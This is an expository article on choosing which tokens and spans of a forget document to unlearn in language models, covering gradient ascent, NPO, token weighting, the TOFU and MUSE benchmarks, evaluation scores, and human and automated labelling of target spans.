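# Choosing which tokens and spans in a forget document to unlearn

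## How unlearning works on text, token by token

Machine unlearning means removing particular information from a trained machine-learning model. In a large language model, the information might be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone make a weapon. Deleting the documents that contain the information and retraining the model from scratch is certain to remove it, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. Developers instead train the existing model a little further so that it gets worse at producing the unwanted text.

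This further training normally uses two collections of text. The forget set contains the documents whose information must be removed, and the retain set contains texts on which the model must perform as well as it did before. Researchers usually judge the unlearned model against a model retrained without the forget set. The unlearned model can under-forget, which leaves some of the information in place, or over-forget, which destroys knowledge or fluency that the retrained model would have.

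Most of the words in a forget document are ordinary language. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, published a collection of questions and answers about authors who do not exist. One question asks what the parents of a writer named Carmen Montenegro did for a living. The answer opens with her name and the remark that both parents had respectable professions, and it ends:

> "her mother worked as a Waiter/Waitress, while her father was an Optometrist."

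Only the two professions answer the question, so they are the target for unlearning. The name repeats the question, and the remaining words could appear in anyone's biography. A forget loss that weights every token equally also trains the model against "her mother worked as a". *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence to compare methods for picking out the words that matter.

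### The loss is a sum over tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ("Optometrist" takes several, the first of them "Opt".) At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

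Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Ordinary training raises this sum. Maini and colleagues divide it by the length of the answer and leave out the question's tokens.

Gradient ascent, the simplest forget loss, turns the training around and minimises the same sum over the forget set $D_f$:

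$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Gradient ascent raises the ordinary training loss, $-\log p$, instead of lowering it. The hope is that if descent on a document taught the model the information, ascent on the same document will roughly remove it. The formula is the same for every token, so halving the probability of "Optometrist" raises the loss by $\log 2$, about 0.69, and so does halving the probability of "her".

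Because gradient ascent alone damages the model, most users add a retain loss on the retain set $D_r$, with a factor $\lambda$ to balance the two. This combination goes by the name of gradient difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced a gentler forget loss, usually shortened to NPO. They started from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and dropped the preferred half:

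$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The reference probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from the model as it was before unlearning. For each answer, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of gradient ascent times a single number,

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

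which equals 1 at the start, when the two models coincide, and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it used to be. A small $\beta$ makes the fall slower, and in the limit of $\beta = 0$ NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

All of these losses fit one general form. In the notation of Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, with $w$ for the token weight, it is

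$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, w) = \sum_{x\in D_r}\sum_t \ell_r(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta) + \sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_t w_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $\ell_r$ is the retain loss and $\ell_f$ the forget loss of one token. Gradient difference sets every weight to 1. NPO amounts, step by step, to gradient ascent with one weight per answer, so "Optometrist" and "her" still get the same treatment. A hard mask would give the tokens of the two professions a weight of 1 and all others 0, and a soft weight can take any value in between. A weight of 0 only takes a token out of the forget loss. It does nothing to protect that token, which has to rely on the retain loss.

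### Why equal weights do damage

A model computes each token's probability from raw scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. If $p$ is the correct token's probability, $z$ is its logit, and $z_j$ runs over the whole vocabulary, then $\log p = z - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative with respect to $z$ is $1 - p$, which is how strongly gradient ascent pushes the token's own logit down. The table follows one token through unlearning as its probability falls from near 1 to near 0. The NPO columns use $\beta = 1$ and treat the token as a complete answer with a starting probability of 0.99.

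| Probability $p$ | $\log p$ | Push under gradient ascent, $1-p$ | NPO weight $W$ | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In ordinary training, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the updates as the model learns to predict the token. Gradient ascent lowers $p$, so the updates are smallest while the model still predicts the token confidently and approach their maximum when it has almost forgotten the token. The loss also has no bound at which training would stop.

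Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same effect by writing the gradient as $1/p$ times the gradient of $p$. They conclude that the tokens a model has already forgotten get the most weight. For the three probabilities in the table, $1/p$ is 1.01, 2 and 100, but the gradient at the logit does not grow this large. The gradient of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as fast as $1/p$ grows, so the product levels off near 1. A constant push that never ends can still wreck a model. For a simple logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point at a constant speed, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

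Every token in the Montenegro sentence goes through this process. A model that has memorised the answer may give "Optometrist" a probability of 0.99, while it might give only 0.5 to a word like "respectable", where the author could have chosen many others. Gradient ascent then at first pushes "respectable" fifty times as hard as "Optometrist".

The same parameters produce "her mother worked as a" for Carmen Montenegro and for everybody else's mother, so a step that makes the phrase less likely in one place makes it less likely in others. Wang and colleagues measured this spillover by taking the dot product of the gradients of the forget loss and the model's loss on other data. Under gradient ascent, the estimated damage to other data tracked the estimated forgetting in both timing and scale. When they removed 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, its score for general usefulness fell from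 0.63 to 0, even though their loss included a term that penalized the model for departing from its old predictions on retain data. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a term may not help because extreme gradients from the forget loss can swamp it.

After two passes over the forget set with a similar loss, one of Maini and colleagues' models began an answer about another invented author in passable English, then got stuck repeating the word "running". Damage was greater for material closer to the forget set. With gradient difference on the 5% split, scores fell most for the other invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for general facts about the world.

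These collapses are weaker evidence for choosing tokens than they appear, because uniform gradient ascent has two faults. It keeps pushing down tokens that are already improbable, and it weights every token equally. In the same 5% experiment, Wang and colleagues kept usefulness at 0.64 with a token weight that fades as the token's probability falls, an approach known as saturation. That weight doesn't depend on which words are professions, so the first fault probably explains most of the collapse. It doesn't explain all the damage, because the model's ability to reproduce the answers it was supposed to keep still fell from 0.83 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is nearly perfect recall.

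NPO also has a brake, but it can still do a lot of harm. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran it for ten epochs on the 5% split, and usefulness fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the words that ChatGPT-4 had marked as unwanted, usefulness fell less, but still by 74%, and the loss on the ordinary words of the forget documents rose even though NPO wasn't applied to them directly. Choosing the right tokens therefore reduces the spillover but doesn't eliminate it, as one would expect when all tokens share the same parameters.

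Sparing ordinary language may also help the forgetting itself. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss alongside NPO from 0 to 2, the unlearned model became more useful and came closer to the retrained model on the forget set. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates of the answers while NPO removes the facts. Similarly, a retrained model asked about Carmen Montenegro's parents would produce a fluent sentence with the wrong jobs.

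### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly test these methods on four public benchmarks, which differ in how the unwanted information got into the model.

TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Experimenters first fine-tune a model on the whole collection and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the authors appear nowhere else, the experimenters know that the model learned about them from this collection, and they can produce a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning on the remaining authors alone.

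*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) moved to longer and more natural texts. In its News task, a model must forget 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles while retaining other BBC articles. In its Books task, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens), and the retain set is pages from a fan encyclopedia about the series. Two of MUSE's scores measure whether the model continues a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content.

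RWKU and WMDP use released models and target knowledge from their original training. The task in RWKU is to remove everything a model knows about a famous real person, and the benchmark also tests reasoning, factual accuracy and fluency. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, and most token-level work uses the ones on biology and cybersecurity. Results are given as accuracy on these questions, where lower is better, and on a general exam such as MMLU, where higher is better. Neither benchmark includes a retrained model for comparison, and a multiple-choice score doesn't show which words a model can no longer write.

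### The standard scores

TOFU's own measure of forgetting is based on the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, after adjusting for length. The wrong answers keep the wording and change the fact, for instance giving Carmen Montenegro's genre as "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction", so the probabilities of the shared wording largely cancel and the ratio depends mainly on the target tokens. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models could come from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. Over-forgetting also lowers forget quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the 1% split, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and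 then dropped sharply.

The retrained model still gives the target tokens a probability well above zero. Koh and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave them an average probability of 0.96 before unlearning, and that the retrained version gave them 0.42 on the 10% split. Part of this presumably comes from words like "Optometrist", whose later pieces are easy to predict after "Opt". Pushing every target token down to 0.01 would go far below the retrained model's level.

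*Model utility*, the usefulness score quoted above, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. Three metrics (the probability of the right answer, its word overlap with the model's own answer, and a rescaled truth ratio) are each measured on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Model utility is close to 0 if any one of the nine numbers is close to 0, and exactly 0 if any one is 0.

*Extraction strength* measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word. If $k$ is the length in tokens of the shortest prefix that suffices, the score is

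$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

The score should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Suppose the Montenegro answer has 30 tokens and "Opt" is the 27th. A model that needs the first 6 tokens to complete the rest scores 0.8. A model that has lost only the father's profession fails until the prompt includes "Opt", so it scores 0.1, although it can still name the mother's profession. A low score therefore shows that the model has lost something in the answer, but this may be a single word, and not necessarily a target token. Some researchers have a second language model judge the meaning of the answers instead.

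Extraction strength has still done well in tests of the scores themselves. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared five scores before and after attacks meant to restore forgotten knowledge, and found extraction strength the most stable overall. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) ranked extraction strength first of twelve scores, based on how well the scores separated models with the knowledge from models without it and how well they held up under further training and compression. The truth ratio separated the models slightly better but was much less robust.

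*PrivLeak*, from MUSE, asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data. It applies a membership test, which looks at the least probable tokens of a text, to forget documents and to comparable documents the model never saw. The AUC expresses how well the test separates the two groups, with 0.5 for chance:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}$$

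Zero is ideal. Negative values indicate under-forgetting, and positive values indicate over-forgetting, where the forget documents have become so improbable that they stand out. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. On that scale, the models of Koh and colleagues scored close to −100 before unlearning, while *GROM* (2026) reports values above 100 for both NPO and gradient difference on the MUSE news articles. Small differences are unreliable because, as *EvoMU* (2026) notes, the underlying membership test can vary considerably with the sample of documents. Dorna and colleagues also found that scores based on such tests hold up poorly under model compression.

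The choice of score can change which method ranks higher. In the 5% experiment on Llama-2-7B, the fading token weight reduced extraction strength on the forget set to 0.005, compared with 0.076 for NPO. NPO had the better forget quality, though neither method came close to 0.05. The rankings differ because extraction strength is best when none of the text remains, while forget quality is best when the model behaves as if it had never read the text.

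## What makes a token part of the target

The target in the Montenegro answer, the two professions, is easy to find, but targets in most forget documents are harder to identify. Researchers define a target token in at least four ways, based on disclosure, meaning, a counterfactual or cost. All four definitions include "Optometrist", but they give different results for names, word pieces, common phrases and prose. A paper may explain its aim with one definition and choose its tokens with another.

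### Four definitions

Under a disclosure rule, a span is a target if it reveals a sensitive attribute. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, add a condition: the attribute must appear in the answer and be absent from the question. They reason that whatever stands in the question came from the user, while anything new in the answer came from the model's memory. To make the rule exact, they break the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ into small facts, and they assume a checker $V$ that returns 1 if a text discloses nothing sensitive and 0 if it does. The target is then the smallest set of facts $F^*$ for which

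$$V(Q, A\setminus F^*) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V\big(Q, A\setminus (F^*\setminus\{f\})\big) = 0 \ \text{ for every } f\in F^*$$

Removing all the facts in $F^*$ makes the answer safe, and putting any one of them back makes it unsafe again. For Carmen Montenegro, $F^*$ contains the mother's profession and the father's. The checker determines what counts as "sensitive" in the formula, and it can be a list of rules, a classifier or another language model.

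Under a definition by meaning, a token is a target if the answer depends on it, whether or not it is sensitive, so the title of a novel counts as much as a home address. Koh and colleagues call tokens that carry the core content of the answer informative, and they call words that serve grammar or repeat the question structural. Yang and colleagues look for words essential to the overall meaning of the text, which is a broader criterion because a text's meaning can include things the question doesn't ask about. In practice, the disclosure rule tends to become a definition by meaning. For example, Cong and colleagues prompt a language model to extract the target facts by finding the smallest values that satisfy the intent of the question, and they add that this differs from privacy.

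A counterfactual definition compares the model with one that never saw the document. A token is a target if the two models would predict it differently, and the natural measure is a log-ratio:

$$\Delta_t = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{retrained}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

"Optometrist" has a large $\Delta$, while "her" has one near zero, because any model of English would predict it there. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, derive this ratio from the goal of matching the retrained model's predictions. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose gradient has the same form as a reinforcement-learning update in which each token gets a reward of $-\Delta_t$. Since nobody has the retrained model in practice, they keep only the sign of the reward, which is −1 for tokens on a list of knowledge tokens and +1 for words of refusal.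 They compile that list beforehand from the facts in the forget set, so they choose the tokens by meaning and use the counterfactual only to decide whether to raise or lower each token's probability. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, stay closer to the definition. They look for tokens whose information is unique to the forget set by comparing two assistant models with different knowledge.

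In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) use a different counterfactual that needs only one model. They mask the nouns in the question and record how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. This measures how much the token depends on the question rather than on the forget document.

Yüce and colleagues define a token as a target if training can suppress it while the model stays close to its best performance on retained text. This definition doesn't require anyone to decide what is sensitive or what an answer means. The same paper also describes ordinary tokens as words the model would produce whether or not it had seen the forget data. The two descriptions often agree, but neither implies the other. For example, an invented surname may be predictable from the question, which makes it ordinary by the second description, but still be a target by the first because suppressing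 it doesn't hurt performance on retained text.

The harm that unlearning a token does to retained text also depends as much on the model as on the token. A flexible enough model could learn never to write "her mother" after this one question without changing its predictions on any retained text, so in principle almost any token could be unlearned with little harm. The definition separates tokens only because, in practice, training a model on one context also changes its predictions in others.

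### Where the definitions disagree

The entries below follow from reasoning about each definition. They are not measurements.

| Case | Disclosure | Meaning | Counterfactual | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name already in the question | No | No | No | Probably, if the name is rare |
| "Waiter" as the profession asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Profession mentioned in passing | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the word |
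| Advice made of common words | Only if sensitive | Yes | Weakly | No |
| "ometrist" after "Opt" | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| Explanation spread over several phrases | Yes, as a set | Yes | Mostly the early words | Doubtful |
| Passage from a novel | No particular word | Often the wrong words | Many words, each a little | Unclear |

Xu and colleagues give an example of a repeated name. Someone asks for the title of Stephen King's first published novel, and the model replies that Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*. Only the title is new, since a model with no knowledge of the book could copy the rest from the question. The name is therefore not a target under the disclosure rule, the meaning test or the comparison with a retrained model. Wu and Zhou's masking would probably mark it, because hiding the name in the question removes the information about who the answer refers to,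 and the probability of the name's first token should drop sharply.

A name that is context in one question can be the target in another. Cong and colleagues show two questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another of TOFU's invented authors. One gives a birthplace, a birth date and a genre and asks for the author's full name, so the name is the target. The other asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does, so the name is context and "civil engineer" is the target. A fixed list of forbidden words therefore can't identify the target, because whether a token belongs to it depends on the token's position in a particular text.

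"Waiter" is a common word, and Zhou and colleagues give common words and stop words as examples of the general words that unlearning should spare. Applying that rule by word frequency would spare the mother's profession. The disclosure and meaning definitions still count it as part of the target. Under the counterfactual definition, a retrained model might occasionally guess that an unknown mother is a waitress, so $\Delta$ is smaller than for "Optometrist" but still large. The cost definition is less reliable here, because pushing "Waiter" down after "her mother worked as a" may also push it down for other people's mothers. Removing the common profession would then do more damage than removing the rare one, even though both are equally secret. The problem may be mild in practice, since the token weights that Yüce and colleagues trained did concentrate on the professions in this answer.

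Choosing tokens by meaning and choosing them by disclosure give different targets for another question in the forget set, which asks how Carmen Montenegro's parental figures influenced her writing. The answer credits them with discipline and a hard-work ethic, and mentions in passing that her father is an optometrist and her mother a waiter or waitress. Yang and colleagues' labels for this answer include "discipline", "meticulous nature", "father", "mother" and "resilience", but neither profession. Omitting the professions is reasonable if the target is whatever answers the question. Under the disclosure rule, both would be targets because they appear only in the answer. A hard mask built from the meaning labels would train the model to forget the professions in the earlier answer but not in this one.

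Some TOFU answers contain no name, date or title. One question asks how Hsiao Yun-Hwa would advise aspiring leadership authors, and the answer is that they should draw lessons from their own experiences and appreciate the diversity and uniqueness of the people they will lead. Judged by meaning, nearly all of this answer is the target, and the hand labels cover most of it. But a retrained model could easily produce similar advice, so little of it counts as target by the counterfactual, and suppressing phrases like "own experiences" would harm the model's other outputs. The counterfactual probably gives the better result here, because there is little to hide in advice that a model could give without having read the document.

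The definitions differ more over word pieces. People mark whole words, so disclosure and meaning labels cover every piece of "Optometrist". Suppose the original model gives "Opt" a probability of 0.99 and the retrained model gives it 0.01, so $\Delta$ is 4.6. After "Opt", the retrained model might give the rest of the word 0.8, since "Optician" is still possible, and $\Delta$ is only 0.2. Suppressing the rest mostly teaches the model to misspell the word, which does harm wherever else the word occurs. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition by locating the association between question and fact in the prediction at the fact's first token, but their training applies to all the listed knowledge tokens. Whole-word labels also distort evaluation, because a method that weights "Opt" heavily and ignores the rest scores lower for what is arguably the right choice.

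Targets that are spread over a sentence raise a similar difficulty. Cong and colleagues discuss a question about how Hsiao Yun-Hwa's identity has influenced her work, whose answer mentions a unique perspective and themes of diversity and inclusion. They treat these phrases as one target and replace them together, so that nobody can reconstruct the content from what is left. A token-by-token counterfactual can miss part of such a target because it conditions on all the preceding tokens. For example, "inclusion" is easy to guess after "diversity and", so it looks ordinary.

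The disclosure rule handles answers with several parts better, but it doesn't always give a unique target. Suppose a birthplace and a birth date are each harmless alone but identify a person together. Removing either makes the answer safe, so there are two smallest sets, and the formula doesn't determine which one to target.

### Copyrighted prose

Novels are the hardest case, because the target is a sequence of words and no single word matters much. Most definitions of a target token come from work on facts. Xu and colleagues consider only factual knowledge about entities. Cong and colleagues say that their rule is easiest to apply to fact-like spans, such as names, relations and identifiers, and harder to apply to more abstract kinds of sensitivity.

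If a disclosure checker flags any run of 50 words copied from the book, removing one word in every 50 is enough to pass, and almost any choice of words would do. The meaning test fails in a worse way because it picks out the words that carry the content of a *Harry Potter* chapter. Those are the characters, places and events, and the retain set of MUSE's books task consists of encyclopedia pages about exactly those. A model can lawfully know who Dumbledore is, but it should lose the ability to recite the chapter, which depends as much on "the" and "said" as on the names.

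The counterfactual copes better, because its scores add up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \Delta_t = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{retrained}}(y\mid x)}$$

If training on the book doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token passage, each $\Delta_t$ is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but the passage as a whole becomes $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ times as probable. Memorisation can thus consist of many small increases in token probability, and a threshold that keeps only tokens with a large $\Delta_t$ would select none of these tokens. For prose, it may be better to spread the forget loss over many tokens than to concentrate it on a few.

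### How people have labelled targets

Yang and colleagues labelled the tokens of TOFU by hand as important or unimportant. Four team members reviewed each question-answer pair, and the team accepted a label if at least half of them agreed on it. This is a weak filter because, with four reviewers and two possible labels, at least one label always passes, and both would pass in a two-two split.

The published label file also needs cleaning before it can be used to score a method. Koh and colleagues found that it joins words without spaces and includes words from the questions. For a question asking for an author's full name, the labels contain "Taipei", "leadership" and the birth date, which all appear in the question. Koh and colleagues wrote a parser to recover the answer spans and corrected some of the results by hand. In the answer about Carmen Montenegro's parental figures, the labels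 are out of order, and the parser returned the fragments "ther" and "the" instead of "father", "mother" and "resilience".

Koh and colleagues also tried to replace the hand labels. They prompted a model trained on all of TOFU to answer each question in one short phrase, and used the words in that phrase as the target. For a question about how readers received Hsiao Yun-Hwa's leadership books, the model's answer was that she was a role model with a fresh perspective. The hand labels cover "diverse authors", "leaders", "fresh" and "welcome view" but leave out "role model", which is arguably the main point.

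These differences changed how well the selection methods scored. Koh and colleagues measured AUC, here the chance that a method gives a random target token more weight than a random ordinary one. A weight that favours improbable tokens scored 0.66 with the hand labels and 0.54 with the extracted phrases. Their own weight, based on the model's uncertainty about the next token, scored at least 0.72 with the hand labels but 0.58 with the extracted phrases, not far above chance. Part of this drop must come from bad phrases, since a single phrase often can't hold an answer with several parts, and Koh and colleagues kept the hand labels for that reason. Still, an AUC measured against one set of labels is weak evidence of how a method would do against another.

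Cong and colleagues gave their annotators the narrower task of marking the sensitive attributes that the answer introduces and skipping anything the question already contains. The annotators, a postgraduate student in computer science and a senior researcher, first tried the rule on a small sample to settle cases such as aliases and partial mentions. Both then labelled a further subset, and the senior researcher resolved the disagreements. They marked 1,739 spans in 400 TOFU pairs and 1,648 in 400 pairs from KnowUnDo, a similar collection of questions about private information.

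That is more than four spans per TOFU answer. The average span length is 27.1, probably in characters, because four spans of 27 tokens would be longer than most of the answers. If so, the annotators marked about 118 characters per answer, compared with 26 for the two professions in the Montenegro answer. So even a rule that excludes everything in the question can select a large part of a typical answer.

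Cong and colleagues measured how often the two human annotators agreed but don't report the figure. Their test was lenient because it counted any overlap between two spans as a match, even if one annotator marked "Optometrist" and the other marked the whole clause. They do report 93.6% agreement between two language models. GPT-4.1-mini repeated the span extraction and exactly reproduced 1,628 of 1,739 spans. The number of human-annotated spans is also 1,739, so it is unclear how independent the human labels were of the automatic ones. The high agreement between models shows that the extraction is repeatable, but both models come from the same developer and could make the same mistakes.

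### Whether the two kinds of token separate

Selective unlearning usually assumes that a forget document divides into target tokens and ordinary tokens. Zhou and colleagues write the answer as the union of a target part and a general part, but note that the general part may share tokens with the retain set. Yüce and colleagues rely on the assumption to prove that their method finds the right tokens. Their proof requires that all the targets can be suppressed together with almost no penalty, and that suppressing any other token carries a clearly larger one. They concede that this "clean dichotomy" may hold only approximately in natural language.

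Wu and Zhou make a stronger assumption, that the average gradients of the target tokens lie in one set of directions in parameter space and those of all other tokens lie at right angles to it. For a small training step, the spillover from one token to another is proportional to the dot product of their gradients, which Wang and colleagues measured. Under Wu and Zhou's assumption this product is zero, so forgetting the targets would leave the other tokens unchanged. The damage to ordinary words that Zhou and colleagues saw under selective NPO is evidence against the assumption, although large training steps could account for some of it.

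The definitions also allow for degrees. $\Delta$ and the retain cost are continuous, so a hard mask needs a threshold, which neither definition includes. Disclosure can be partial too, even in an answer written to be safe. Cong and colleagues replace "civil engineer" with the statement that the father works in a technical field, which still reveals something about his job. For gender identity, they allow no related description.

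The retrained model gives the hand-labelled target tokens an average probability of 0.42, which implies that many of them are fairly predictable without the forget documents. By the counterfactual standard, those tokens hardly belong to the target.

Some methods need precise labels more than others. Cong and colleagues train the model to prefer an edited answer to the original, with extra weight on the marked spans. They tested this on the 10% split with deliberately faulty labels. With the original labels, the model forgot 89% of the target knowledge. When they widened every span by three or five tokens, the figure rose to 93% and retained knowledge held steady, but answers to the forget questions became less relevant, falling from 4.20 to 3.63 on a five-point scale with the five-token margin. When they moved the spans onto harmless information, the model still forgot 78%, which suggests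 that much of the forgetting in this method doesn't come from the labels.

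## Marking target spans with annotators and language tools

A few people can label the 400 question-answer pairs in TOFU's largest forget set, but hand labelling is too slow for a million tokens of novels or a steady stream of deletion requests. Several groups therefore automate it with a prompted large language model, a grammatical parser, or a small model that predicts hidden words. These tools produce a hard mask from the forget document before unlearning starts. They don't test the model being unlearned, so the mask doesn't reflect whether that model has learned a particular fact.

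### Spans marked and checked by a large model

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, proposed SEUL, a method that applies gradient ascent only to marked spans. If $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the marked spans of a forget document $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SEUL}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sum_{t\in s_i} \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

One reason for the restriction is that people could abuse deletion requests by padding their personal data with common knowledge and asking the developer to remove all of it. To simulate this, Wang, Zeng and colleagues added the statement that Trump is the 45th president of the United States to every forget document. After gradient ascent on the whole documents, the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B could no longer finish "Trump is the 45th" correctly. After SEUL, it still could. This result comes from a single prompt, though, and SEUL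 picked its spans here by their low probability, without an annotator.

For more precise labels, they use ChatGPT in two stages:

1. ChatGPT receives a few worked examples and the forget document, and lists the spans that could leak private information. A program checks that each span matches the original text exactly.
2. ChatGPT receives the spans again without the document and scores each one 0, 1 or 2 for sensitivity. SEUL drops the spans that score 0.

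Hiding the document makes the second judgement more independent of the first, but it also removes context that can make a span sensitive. An email address looks private without context, but "civil engineer" looks like an ordinary occupation unless the annotator knows it describes Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. If ChatGPT scores that span 0, the model keeps a fact it was supposed to forget. The check probably suits addresses and phone numbers better than the kind of facts in TOFU.

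To test the labels, two people marked the sensitive spans in 50 texts from a public collection of 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models have memorised.

| Labelled by | Spans per text | Share of text marked | Human spans covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 | 3.1% | |
| ChatGPT, two stages | 4.5 | 9.5% | 75.1% |
| Low token probability | 8.6 | 13.7% | 72.0% |
| Named-entity recognition | 19.2 | 8.9% | 5.3% |

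ChatGPT marked three times as much text as the people did, but covered only 75% of their spans. If it also covered about 75% of the text they marked, roughly three-quarters of what it marked was text they had left unmarked. Missing a quarter of the spans is the more serious error for privacy, because an unmarked phone number gets a weight of 0.

Named-entity recognition, which looks for names of things such as people, places and organisations, did no better than chance. A random mask over 8.9% of the text would cover about 8.9% of what people marked. In an example using a software licence, ChatGPT and the probability rule both found the email address at the top, while the recogniser mostly picked out possible entities that weren't sensitive.

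The annotators marked only about 90 spans in total, so ChatGPT's lead of three percentage points over the probability rule amounts to about three spans. ChatGPT also marked nearly a third less text than the rule did, which is a clearer difference.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues then tested whether the ChatGPT labels led to better unlearning. They made GPT-Neo 125M forget 32 passages, once with spans chosen by probability and once with ChatGPT's spans, and stopped the second run when the model had forgotten at least as much sensitive text as in the first. They measured the damage to the model by perplexity on four dialogue datasets, where a lower value means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 43.6 before unlearning, 179.8 after unlearning with the probability-chosen spans, and 102.4 with ChatGPT's. Gradient ascent on the whole passages raised it to 539.1.

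The other scores hardly differed. Average accuracy on eight classification tasks was 41.5% with spans chosen by ChatGPT and 41.0% with spans chosen by probability, and the word overlap between the model's dialogue replies and the reference replies was the same.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues call the ChatGPT run an oracle, but ChatGPT's labels miss a quarter of the human spans, so the run can't show how well the best selection would do. The comparison also favours ChatGPT's labels because the forgetting scores count only tokens inside ChatGPT's spans. That run therefore trained directly on the tokens used to decide when to stop, and it finished in 13.0 passes over the data instead of 16.2. The 125M model is also unusually fragile. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, SEUL with probability-chosen spans raised perplexity only from 26.0 to 28.3, so better labels could prevent little damage there.

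### Nouns and names from a parser

A parser costs almost nothing to run, and the text never has to leave the developer's computer. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, used spaCy, a free software library that identifies parts of speech and names, and treated every noun and named entity as a target. Their forget loss takes the original model's prediction at each position, lowers the logit of the token to be forgotten, and trains the model to imitate the adjusted prediction. The focused version of the method does this only for the selected tokens:

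$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{1}_e(x_t)\, H\big(p_{\mathrm{adjusted}},\, p_\theta\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_e(x_t)$ is 1 if the token belongs to a noun or named entity and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. On memorised passages from the collection SEUL used, the focused version gave GPT-Neo a better trade-off between forgetting and writing quality than the unfocused one. Dong and colleagues say that selecting nouns and entities is a strong simplification that may sometimes miss the sensitive information.

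The sentence about Carmen Montenegro's parents shows why. Its nouns are "Carmen", "Montenegro", "parents", "professions", "mother", "Waiter", "Waitress", "father" and "Optometrist", but only three are part of the target. An entity recogniser would probably mark "Carmen Montenegro" and neither profession, because occupations aren't among the usual entity types. Training with that mask would make the model forget the name in the question but not the answer.

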